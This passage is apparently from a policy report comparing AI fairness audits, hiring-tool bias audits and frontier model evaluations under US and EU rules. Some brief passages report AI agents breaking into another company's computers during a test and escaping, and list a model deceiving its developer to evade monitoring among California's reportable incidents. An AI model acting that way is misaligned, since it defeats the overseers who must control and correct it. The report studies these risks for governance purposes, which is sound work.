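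The threat had been settled in advance, so respondents argued mainly about how to manage it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, wanted NIST to reorder the draft's seven objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. IAPS also asked NIST to consider "available affordances", Apollo Research's term for the tools and opportunities a model has.

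SIIA, a trade association for software companies, wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where nobody yet knew how to measure the risk. Its members would find aspirational practices easier to ignore than recommended ones, but a later laboratory trial with 153 novices showed that the measurement problem was real.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made an argument close to the auditors' own, but with different motives. In 2023 it had told NTIA that regulators should concentrate on organisations that deploy algorithms, not those that develop them. In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), it asked NIST to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context, and to track misuse after deployment by collecting incident reports. An auditor could support both 2024 requests, but usually wants evidence from deployment in addition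 to obligations on developers, while the think tank's 2023 position would have moved attention away from developers.

Civil liberties groups also commented. EPIC responded to the first draft in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024). CDT responded to the second in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which lists the fair design and use of AI among CDT's priorities. NIST had not asked the groups to rank anything, so their participation does not mean that they ranked misuse above discrimination.

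The second draft appeared in January 2025. NIST had used feedback from more than 70 experts, according to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), an article on an auditing firm's website that the firm later updated. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigns for AI safety, welcomed changes in line with its own advice, including more detail on timing across a model's life. Its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) is good evidence that the group got some of what it wanted, but weaker evidence that its advice was the reason, because the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had also asked NIST to pay more attention to the stages of a model's life.

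In a comment to a related NIST consultation, Wichita State University and others sorted AI testing into schools of thought. They described "evals", the school that includes METR and Apollo Research, as the newest, the closest to AI developers and the furthest from traditional testing practice. An algorithmic auditor might see these traits as faults.

### Discrimination in the drafts of the European code

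The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission. They led four working groups, three of which dealt with systemic risk, and published three drafts before the final text. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) credits hundreds of participants from industry, academia and civil society. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the Commission invited written comments until 30 March 2025 and promised separate workshops for model providers and member state representatives. It said the chairs also planned to invite civil society groups and companies that build on the models to other workshops.

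The drafters changed their minds about discrimination as they went along:

| Version | How the text ranked risks | Position of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One list of six systemic risks | On the list, as large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Systemic risks, and "additional risks for consideration" | Critics said it had become optional |
| Third draft, March 2025 | A main list, and further risks in an appendix | Assessment of risks to fundamental rights became voluntary |
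| Final code, July 2025 | Four risks that every signatory must assess, and a process for identifying others | An example to consider during that process |

The third draft provoked the strongest protest. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of organisations told the Commission that the drafters had downgraded risks to fundamental rights, as well as the risks from child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that had sat on three of the working groups, objected that assessing discrimination, privacy violations and threats to democracy had become "optional", and that companies no longer had to disclose much about their models.

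The most substantial argument came from CDT, in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The draft code concentrated on risks that arise strictly from a model's most advanced capabilities. CDT replied that these models would also amplify existing risks because so many applications would be built on them. Suppose 500 employers use the same model to screen 2,000 applicants each, half of them from one ethnic group, and the model's bias lowers that group's selection rate by two percentage points. About 10,000 people would lose an opportunity, though each employer might notice nothing unusual.

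The drafters based their narrower view on the Act's definition of systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, since a much weaker model could produce the same bias in hiring. But the definition also names negative effects on fundamental rights and mentions risks that spread at scale, so CDT's reading had support too. The dispute is over whether scale alone can make an ordinary harm systemic, and the Act's wording doesn't clearly settle it.

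Frontier evaluators also had reason to be disappointed. Their main concerns, such as weapons and loss of control, stayed on the list. But the third draft narrowed the role of third-party evaluations and removed performance targets, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025). In Washington, by contrast, safety researchers at GovAI had asked for compulsory outside audits both before and after release.

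The law firm Slaughter and May noted that several large providers had said they would not sign the previous version. A voluntary code is of little use without the main companies, so these providers could influence the drafters in a way that no civil society group could. The changes in the third draft fit that explanation, although it is not clear from the published drafts what persuaded the chairs.

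The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. Every company that signs must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, starting from broad categories that include fundamental rights, with discrimination as an example. This requirement is stronger than a voluntary appendix, but a company may still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination.

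Outside evaluators got more of what they asked for. Signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk the signatory has identified, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the signatory cannot find anyone qualified after a proper search. After release, signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. They may not retaliate, legally or by technical means, against these evaluators if they follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

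Those terms include much of what the Mozilla project had asked for in Washington two years earlier. But the company selects the evaluators, and their work under the code covers the systemic risks the company has identified. If the company decides that discrimination is not one of them, the code does not require it to give anyone access to check.

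## What laws and technical standards require

People who write laws and standards have to choose which harm to look for, how to measure it and who should measure it. Each choice tends to follow one group's idea of what testing is for.

### New York City's rule for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Each year, an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex and race. The employer must also post a summary online and tell applicants about the tool. The audit measures harm as fairness researchers do, as an unequal share of opportunities, while the duty to publish is closer to the auditors' tradition.

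The number is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 28 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.28/0.40, or 0.70. That is below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule, which US agencies have used to spot possible discrimination. But the city's law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool. The ratio also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. With only 100 applicants in each group, a fair tool would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time.

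For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity among the applicants an employer chooses to interview. If 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1. But an employer that interviews only the top 20 scorers might interview 4 women and 16 men, a ratio of 0.25.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for these documents from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The study could not tell whether the other employers had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. It calls this situation "null compliance". Two companies could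 use the same software, but only the one that gave its score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those reports were below 0.80, perhaps because employers prefer to publish good results. In related interviews, several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Not posting an audit risks fines of up to $1,500 a day, or about $547,500 a year, but posting a bad ratio may provide evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more.

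*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger collection of 116 audits in 44 reports published by November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier nine in 386, because it counts audits rather than ratios. The earlier reports had about 30 ratios each, so if the low ratios were scattered among them at random, about half the reports would contain at least one.

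Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the calculations left them out. Suppose another 50 people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 28/150 and their impact ratio 0.47. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.30. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for every audit that disclosed enough information, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80 under the worst assumptions about the missing people. The figure was 28% when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest.

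Some audits included no real applicants. The law permits "test data" when an employer has too few records, and some auditors made up scores with a random-number generator, which can reveal nothing about the tool. Employers may also pool their records, so a company can post an audit that includes little or no data from its own hiring. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose firm sells software for complying with the law, raised similar concerns about data and metrics in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

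In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The city relies on complaints, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. Even when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools, 75% never reached the responsible department.

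The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has more money and staff and counts algorithmic decisions among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Stricter enforcement may produce more audits, but city officials will still have no pass mark to enforce.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act covers a much broader range of harms. The largest platforms and search engines must assess each year how their services contribute to "systemic risks", which include illegal content, damage to elections, harm to minors and violations of fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. The companies must reduce those risks and pay an independent organisation to audit whether they have met the Act's obligations.

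The method comes from financial auditing. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services connected with the audit in the previous year, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. Large accounting and consulting firms do most of the audits. In the first round, which produced reports in late 2024, EY audited Google and Meta, and FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI, a smaller specialist, audited Wikipedia and also produced a fifth of the New York reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

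A platform that fails its audit faces consequences that a company reporting a bad ratio in New York does not. It has a month to explain how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations, and the European Commission can use the report as evidence in a case that may end in a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. But the platform chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did when their auditors reported false readings. It also supplies the benchmarks against which it claims to comply. An auditor may therefore confirm that a platform followed its procedure for protecting elections without finding out whether the procedure made elections safer.

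Now that the Commission has listed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, OpenAI will need one of these audits too.

### California's definition of a catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes its idea of harm from frontier evaluation. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk, under the law, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

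- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must also state to what extent outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but they don't have to use any. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier draft that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030.

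Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four types:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
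3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face incident did not require a report under these definitions. Nobody is known to have died or been hurt, which rules out the first and third types, and the damage was far too small to be the catastrophe that the second requires. Only the fourth type could apply without any victims, but breaking into another company's computers is not deceiving one's own developer, and the agents did it during a test.

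SB 53's reporting rule fits poorly with the rest of the law. Three of the four types of incident that developers must report involve harm that has already happened. A rule meant to prevent disasters would also collect near misses, as aviation regulators do. The law partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But those summaries contain the company's own judgement of the risk, and descriptions of particular failures would help officials check it.

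### European powers over general-purpose models

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, require access to a model through a programming interface or to its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can order the company to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

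These powers combine inside access with independence from the company, whereas testers elsewhere have had to give up some of one to get the other. Experts appointed by the Commission would not need the company's invitation, and the company could not dismiss them after a critical finding.

The Commission may evaluate a model only if the company's documents do not settle whether it complies, or if the Commission is investigating systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A company whose agents escaped during a test could argue that this exemption covers the incident, even though the escape affected other people's computers.

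The Act also defines a serious incident more broadly than California's law does. Its definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination could qualify, so companies subject to both laws may have to treat it as an incident under the Act but not under California's law. In practice, much will depend on the voluntary code of practice, which lets companies decide whether discrimination is a systemic risk of their model.

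### The White House Accord

The US government has so far relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) described the accord as "morally binding", with scope for federal legislation later. The vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

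The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the government and the companies agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

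Because the minimum standards are internal, six companies could write six different ones, and each could pass an audit against its own. The list of deadlines also leaves open who counts as an external auditor, so a company might name an evaluator such as METR or an accounting firm. An accounting firm would be used to checking whether controls operate as described, but might have little idea whether they would stop a model that was trying to evade them. Accounting firms are interested in the work. EY's *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) was advising company boards on the subject by November.

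The accord leans towards the frontier evaluators' concerns because it deals with the safety of the most capable models. Its overseers also have a particular view of safety, since the Director of National Intelligence chairs the government task force, chartered in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The published deadlines offer little help to a job applicant whom a hiring tool has treated unfairly.

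### What the standards cover

Laws often leave the details to technical standards, which can favour one group's view as much as a law can. In Special Publication 1270, issued in March 2022 on identifying and managing bias in AI, NIST distinguished three sources of bias. Systemic bias comes from institutions, such as an employer that has long promoted mostly men. Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative data or a poorly chosen model. Human bias comes from people's habits of thought, such as a recruiter's readiness to trust a score that confirms a first impression. NIST warned that correcting the data alone would leave much of the bias in place. Selbst and colleagues had made a similar argument to fairness researchers three years earlier.

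That publication describes dangers that can arise when an organisation uses a system as intended, while NIST's later guidance on capable models, AI 800-1, deals only with deliberate misuse. An engineer could follow either document fully without noticing the problem the other describes.

Fairness testing and frontier AI evaluation also differ in how much the public can see. Defense One (2026) reported that a presidential order in June 2026 gave NIST and other agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Secrecy is reasonable for a test of hacking ability, since the questions might help an attacker. But fairness researchers could not check the construct validity of a benchmark they were not allowed to read.

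International standards concentrate on management. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, describes how an organisation should run its AI work, with policies, risk assessments and regular reviews. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. These bodies must be impartial, employ auditors who understand both AI and management systems, and allow enough time for the size and complexity of each audit. National accreditation bodies can then check the certifiers. Accredited certifiers are the closest the field has to licensed auditors, but they do what Mökander calls process-oriented auditing, so a certificate is weak evidence of how any particular product behaves.

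JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards to support the AI Act. A company that follows them will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, so the committee's members influence what the law means in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, counted 143 members in January 2025, of whom 55% worked for companies or consultancies and about 9% represented civil society. National standards bodies cast the votes, so a trade union federation can only join the discussion.

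The count comes from a campaign group, and companies employ many of the people who know how such systems work. Their expertise is a good reason to have them draft a method for testing software, but a weaker reason to let them decide how large a difference between groups is tolerable. CDT had warned about that value judgement in Washington.

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, partly because the standards were not ready. Even once those rules apply, the maker of a hiring tool can normally assess its own compliance, so New York City requires more outside scrutiny than the EU in this respect.

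### How bias left official testing

In February 2025, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute, dropped bias from its work and gave it a team on criminal misuse, to be run with the Home Office. Other British bodies can still investigate discrimination. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools in 2024 and made almost 300 recommendations. Dropping bias from the institute's work mattered most for general-purpose models, because the institute had access to them before release and the other bodies did not.

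The United States went further. Within days of taking office in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a focus on security and competitiveness. Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, NIST was to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risk. An accompanying order required federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, as Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* explains.

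So officials were still interested in some kinds of bias. The administration described the order as keeping "ideological biases or social agendas" out of government in its June 2026 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. When the renamed American centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, it measured how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives, which is a test of political slant. That test does not measure whether the models treated job applicants differently by race, which a fairness researcher would want to know.

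Federal policy has also weakened the law behind the impact ratio. In April 2025 another order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. New York's law depends partly on employers' fear that a poor ratio will attract a federal investigation, so it now puts less pressure on them, though applicants can still sue. In December 2025 an order set up a process to identify state AI laws that the administration might challenge, and in January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force solely for that purpose, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*. The December order criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination on the grounds that it might force models to produce false results.

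Frontier evaluators did not necessarily want the institutes' remits to change. Governments had been testing for bias and catastrophic misuse in the same institutes, and frontier evaluators lose nothing when their colleagues measure discrimination. But the new remits closely match the division between the groups, and fewer officials now have both an interest in fairness researchers' findings and access to unreleased models.

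### Audits without an agreed standard

For all their differences, these rules share a weakness. In most cases the company under examination chooses the auditor, supplies the standard for the audit, or does both:

| Rule | Who chooses the outside tester | What the results are compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The employer | Nothing; the law requires only that the ratios appear |
| Digital Services Act | The platform | The Act's obligations, using benchmarks the platform supplies |
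| SB 53 | The developer, if it uses one | The developer's own published framework |
| AI Act, for general-purpose models | The developer under the code of practice; the Commission for its own evaluations | The Act's obligations, which the code lets developers meet partly by setting their own limits on risk |
| White House Accord | The company | The company's own minimum standards |

Financial auditors also work for the companies they examine, but they apply accounting rules that the client didn't write, and a regulator or professional body can take away their licence. Nobody licenses auditors of hiring tools or frontier models this way. Cen and Alur point out that even New York's detailed rules leave auditors to decide what access and evidence they need and how to interpret what they find. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) observes that both American and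 European law are often vague about what it means to "audit" an AI.

A vague duty may still be better than none. New York's audits are poor evidence about individual employers, but without them Gerchick and colleagues would have had nothing to examine, and the gaps in the data would have stayed hidden. However, people may trust a tool just because an auditor says it passed. One auditor whose reports Gerchick and colleagues collected declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which it had failed anyone.

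Some legislators want to regulate the auditors. In June 2026 two California lawmakers, Jerry McNerney and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, announced that they would amend their bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, so that together they set standards for independent assessments (MLex, *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems*, 2026). By August, similar ideas in Congress and the states had started a wider argument about how to hold AI companies to account (Whitford, *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026).

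The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed. It objected that the framework's obligations read as a list but were really a sequence, and that some of them, including third-party audits, depended on unstated prerequisites. Auditors need a standard to apply, and their verdicts aren't worth much until someone has judged them competent. Under the White House timetable, however, the six companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, a month before their minimum standards are due.

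## Methods the groups have borrowed from one another

People who test AI have borrowed methods from each other and from older fields, such as accounting and accident investigation, to fill the gaps in these rules. They had to change most of these methods, and some methods lost a feature that had made them useful.

### From model cards to audit cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed that anyone who releases a machine-learning model should publish a model card with it, a short document explaining what the model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. The format suits a model with one job, such as detecting smiles in photographs. Frontier developers turned it into the much longer system card, which they publish with a new general-purpose model. Because these models have no single purpose, system cards concentrate on dangerous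 abilities and safeguards more than on error rates for particular groups. The developer usually writes either kind of card, and readers may learn little about who did the tests or under what conditions.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar document about the evaluation itself. They drew its contents from 25 papers by fairness researchers and frontier evaluators. Auditors would fill in six fields and, throughout the card, justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their work. The researchers then scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on frontier systems to see how much of this information evaluators already disclosed. They gave 2 for full disclosure, 1 for minimal disclosure and 0 for none.

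| Field | What the auditor discloses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The scope and purpose, and what would make the result out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | The kind of access, time, computing power and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the company chose and paid the auditors, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
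| Review | Independent checks, and how readers can ask for corrections | 1.10 |

Only three reports disclosed anything about selection, contracts or conflicts of interest, and those mostly described the people who provided a human baseline. Seven reports specified the auditors' access or resources. None explained what change to the system would make its findings obsolete. Reports differed widely even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents having averages from 0.56 to 1.44.

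These omissions matter most when a test finds nothing. If an evaluator reports no sign that a model can plan a cyberattack, readers need to know how long she searched and whether the developer could have hired someone else after a worse result.

The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report that explained why nobody had reviewed it would get full marks for review. Readers cannot easily check what an auditor writes on the card. Governments and companies rarely ask for the missing details. Of the 21 laws, policies and other frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined, only two called for disclosure of auditors' access and resources.

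Some later reports do fill in the two fields that earlier reports most often left empty. METR disclosed how long it had worked on Claude Mythos 5.1, that it took no payment, and what editing rights Anthropic had, although it may have had its own reasons for including these details.

### What frontier testing took from accountants

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the most ambitious proposal to copy another profession. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if companies adopted the proposal. The paper uses "auditing", as Brundage's institute does, to mean third-party checks of developers' claims and practices, and it calls for auditors to have secure access to non-public information.

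Financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, so that readers know how far to rely on a verdict. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Duration | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
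| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals of several systems, samples of training logs, past incidents and staff in several departments | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years | The internals of every model, and any process or decision they choose to examine | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

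At AAL-1, auditors largely believe what the company tells them. At AAL-4, they assume that the company may be trying to deceive them, but nobody could yet carry out an audit at that level. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. It recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The paper also takes from accountants the habit of examining a whole organisation. An auditor could correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled, yet miss a riskier version that only its staff use. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, because the auditor has mistaken one part of the company for the whole. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Their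 definitions give no example of discrimination, so fairness researchers would find little of their work in the plan.

The comparison with accounting works best for factual claims. If a developer says it ran a safety test before a release, an auditor can inspect the logs, much as an accountant checks an invoice. The comparison works less well for the overall verdict. Accountants have detailed rules for deciding whether a company has recorded a sale correctly, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no accepted criteria of similar detail. Two competent auditors could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its risk is low. Accounts also cover a year that has ended, whereas a company can change a model the day after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer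 hold.

Financial auditing also has a weakness that the borrowers would rather not copy, which is that clients choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Other professions consider an auditor's independence doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies in the White House Accord, all paying equal fees, would get 16.7% of its income from each, which exceeds both limits.

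The paper called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors, but under the accord the six companies hire their own.

Researchers have also applied accountants' methods to more ordinary software. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an audit, which checks a released system's results for faults, from assurance, which also examines how people built the system and helps them improve it. The paper's method combines interviews, a rubric of good practice and a report template adapted from business accounting. The researchers tried it on a private firm's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each.

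There is early evidence that the method is usable, but the researchers applied it themselves and did not try to show that a better process leads to better results. They also define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system, so an employee from another department might qualify.

### Who should write the standards

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that writing fixed standards for auditors who lack them could do harm, because such standards multiply, conflict with each other and quickly become outdated. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, OpenAI had changed its underlying model and added the ability to handle images. In early 2023, programmers built AutoGPT, which linked several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, a use that no earlier audit of the model had tested for.

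Manheim and colleagues would prefer a permanent board that keeps revising the methods. The board would examine how companies collect data, train models and handle warnings from staff, as well as the finished model. Its members would include people whom AI systems have harmed. Including them draws on the algorithmic auditors' tradition, which most proposals for frontier auditing mention only briefly.

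Brundage and colleagues want a body that oversees the auditors too. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the work of financial auditors. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, asked in November who audits the AI auditors. In Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, she called the lack of such oversight a giant loophole in the White House deal. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it might benefit from a rule that favoured accredited auditors.

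A board could decide who may call themselves an auditor and which tests are out of date. It would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and industry could capture it as easily as it could capture an evaluator. The danger of outdated rules doesn't justify having none, because a company can't be sure of passing an audit once someone has written down what counts as failure.

### Investigating failures as accidents

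After a plane or car crash, investigators ask what operators and managers did as well as which part failed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) used such investigations to test the vocabulary of AI safety. It compared real failures with three of the five technical problems listed in an influential 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The 2016 paper's six authors included Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who later led Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and Transluce, respectively.

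One problem is "safe exploration", or how a system can learn without doing damage. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the person who was supposed to take over was looking at a phone. US accident investigators found that Uber already had a way to supervise its drivers but that managers rarely used it, and they blamed an "inadequate safety culture".

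Another problem is "scalable oversight", or how to train a system when checking its work is rare or expensive. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on IBM's Watson to recommend treatments. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they trained Watson on guidelines and journal articles. In 2018 regulators approved a new cancer drug after results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The programme closed before any physician trusted Watson enough to use it on real patients.

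For the third problem, "negative side effects", Raji and Dobbe used the example of the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's recommendations. Subscribers sued over the exposure of their viewing records. The 2016 list treats such harm as something the designer failed to foresee, but a company may also knowingly accept harm to other people.

Raji and Dobbe chose the cases themselves, so the cases show that the technical vocabulary leaves things out, but not how often that matters. The method also requires an accident to investigate, which limits its use for unprecedented disasters. Frontier evaluators now do similar work. METR examined the Hugging Face incident after it happened, and when its researcher tested Anthropic's monitors, the result depended on whether they were reading his notes. As in the Uber case, how well the safeguard worked depended on how the company used it.

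Other researchers have applied safety engineers' terms to larger collections of cases. Raji and colleagues did this with 283 failures in 2022. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) applies the term "failure mode", the specific way a system departs from its intended function, to 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Its researchers had to use the term in a weaker sense, because they could record only that a harm and a failure appeared in the same incident, while an engineer can often take a broken machine apart to find the cause.

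### A science of evaluation

In March 2025, people from several of these traditions made a joint proposal, *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025). They came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft Research, Hugging Face and several universities. They argued that a science needs testable theories, instruments that give consistent results, and a habit of improving both. Developers of AI benchmarks, by contrast, often expect a new test to be obsolete within months.

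They drew three lessons from older fields. The first is to measure what happens in real use. An American database of reported side effects helped doctors discover that Covid vaccines could inflame the heart, and officials adjusted the recommended dose for males aged 12 to 17. By the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations had accounted for how people interact with the system.

Measurements also have to improve over time, because experience can show that the original definition of what to measure was too narrow. This extends the argument of Wallach and colleagues about construct validity. Car safety once meant mainly better drivers, then also how well a car protects its passengers, and later the safety of pedestrians. A developer might likewise learn after release that users misunderstand code a model wrote correctly, and add a test of whether people can read it.

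Testing needs institutions and money. In 2022, running Stanford's HELM benchmarks once on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees, even though two companies waived their charges, and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips.

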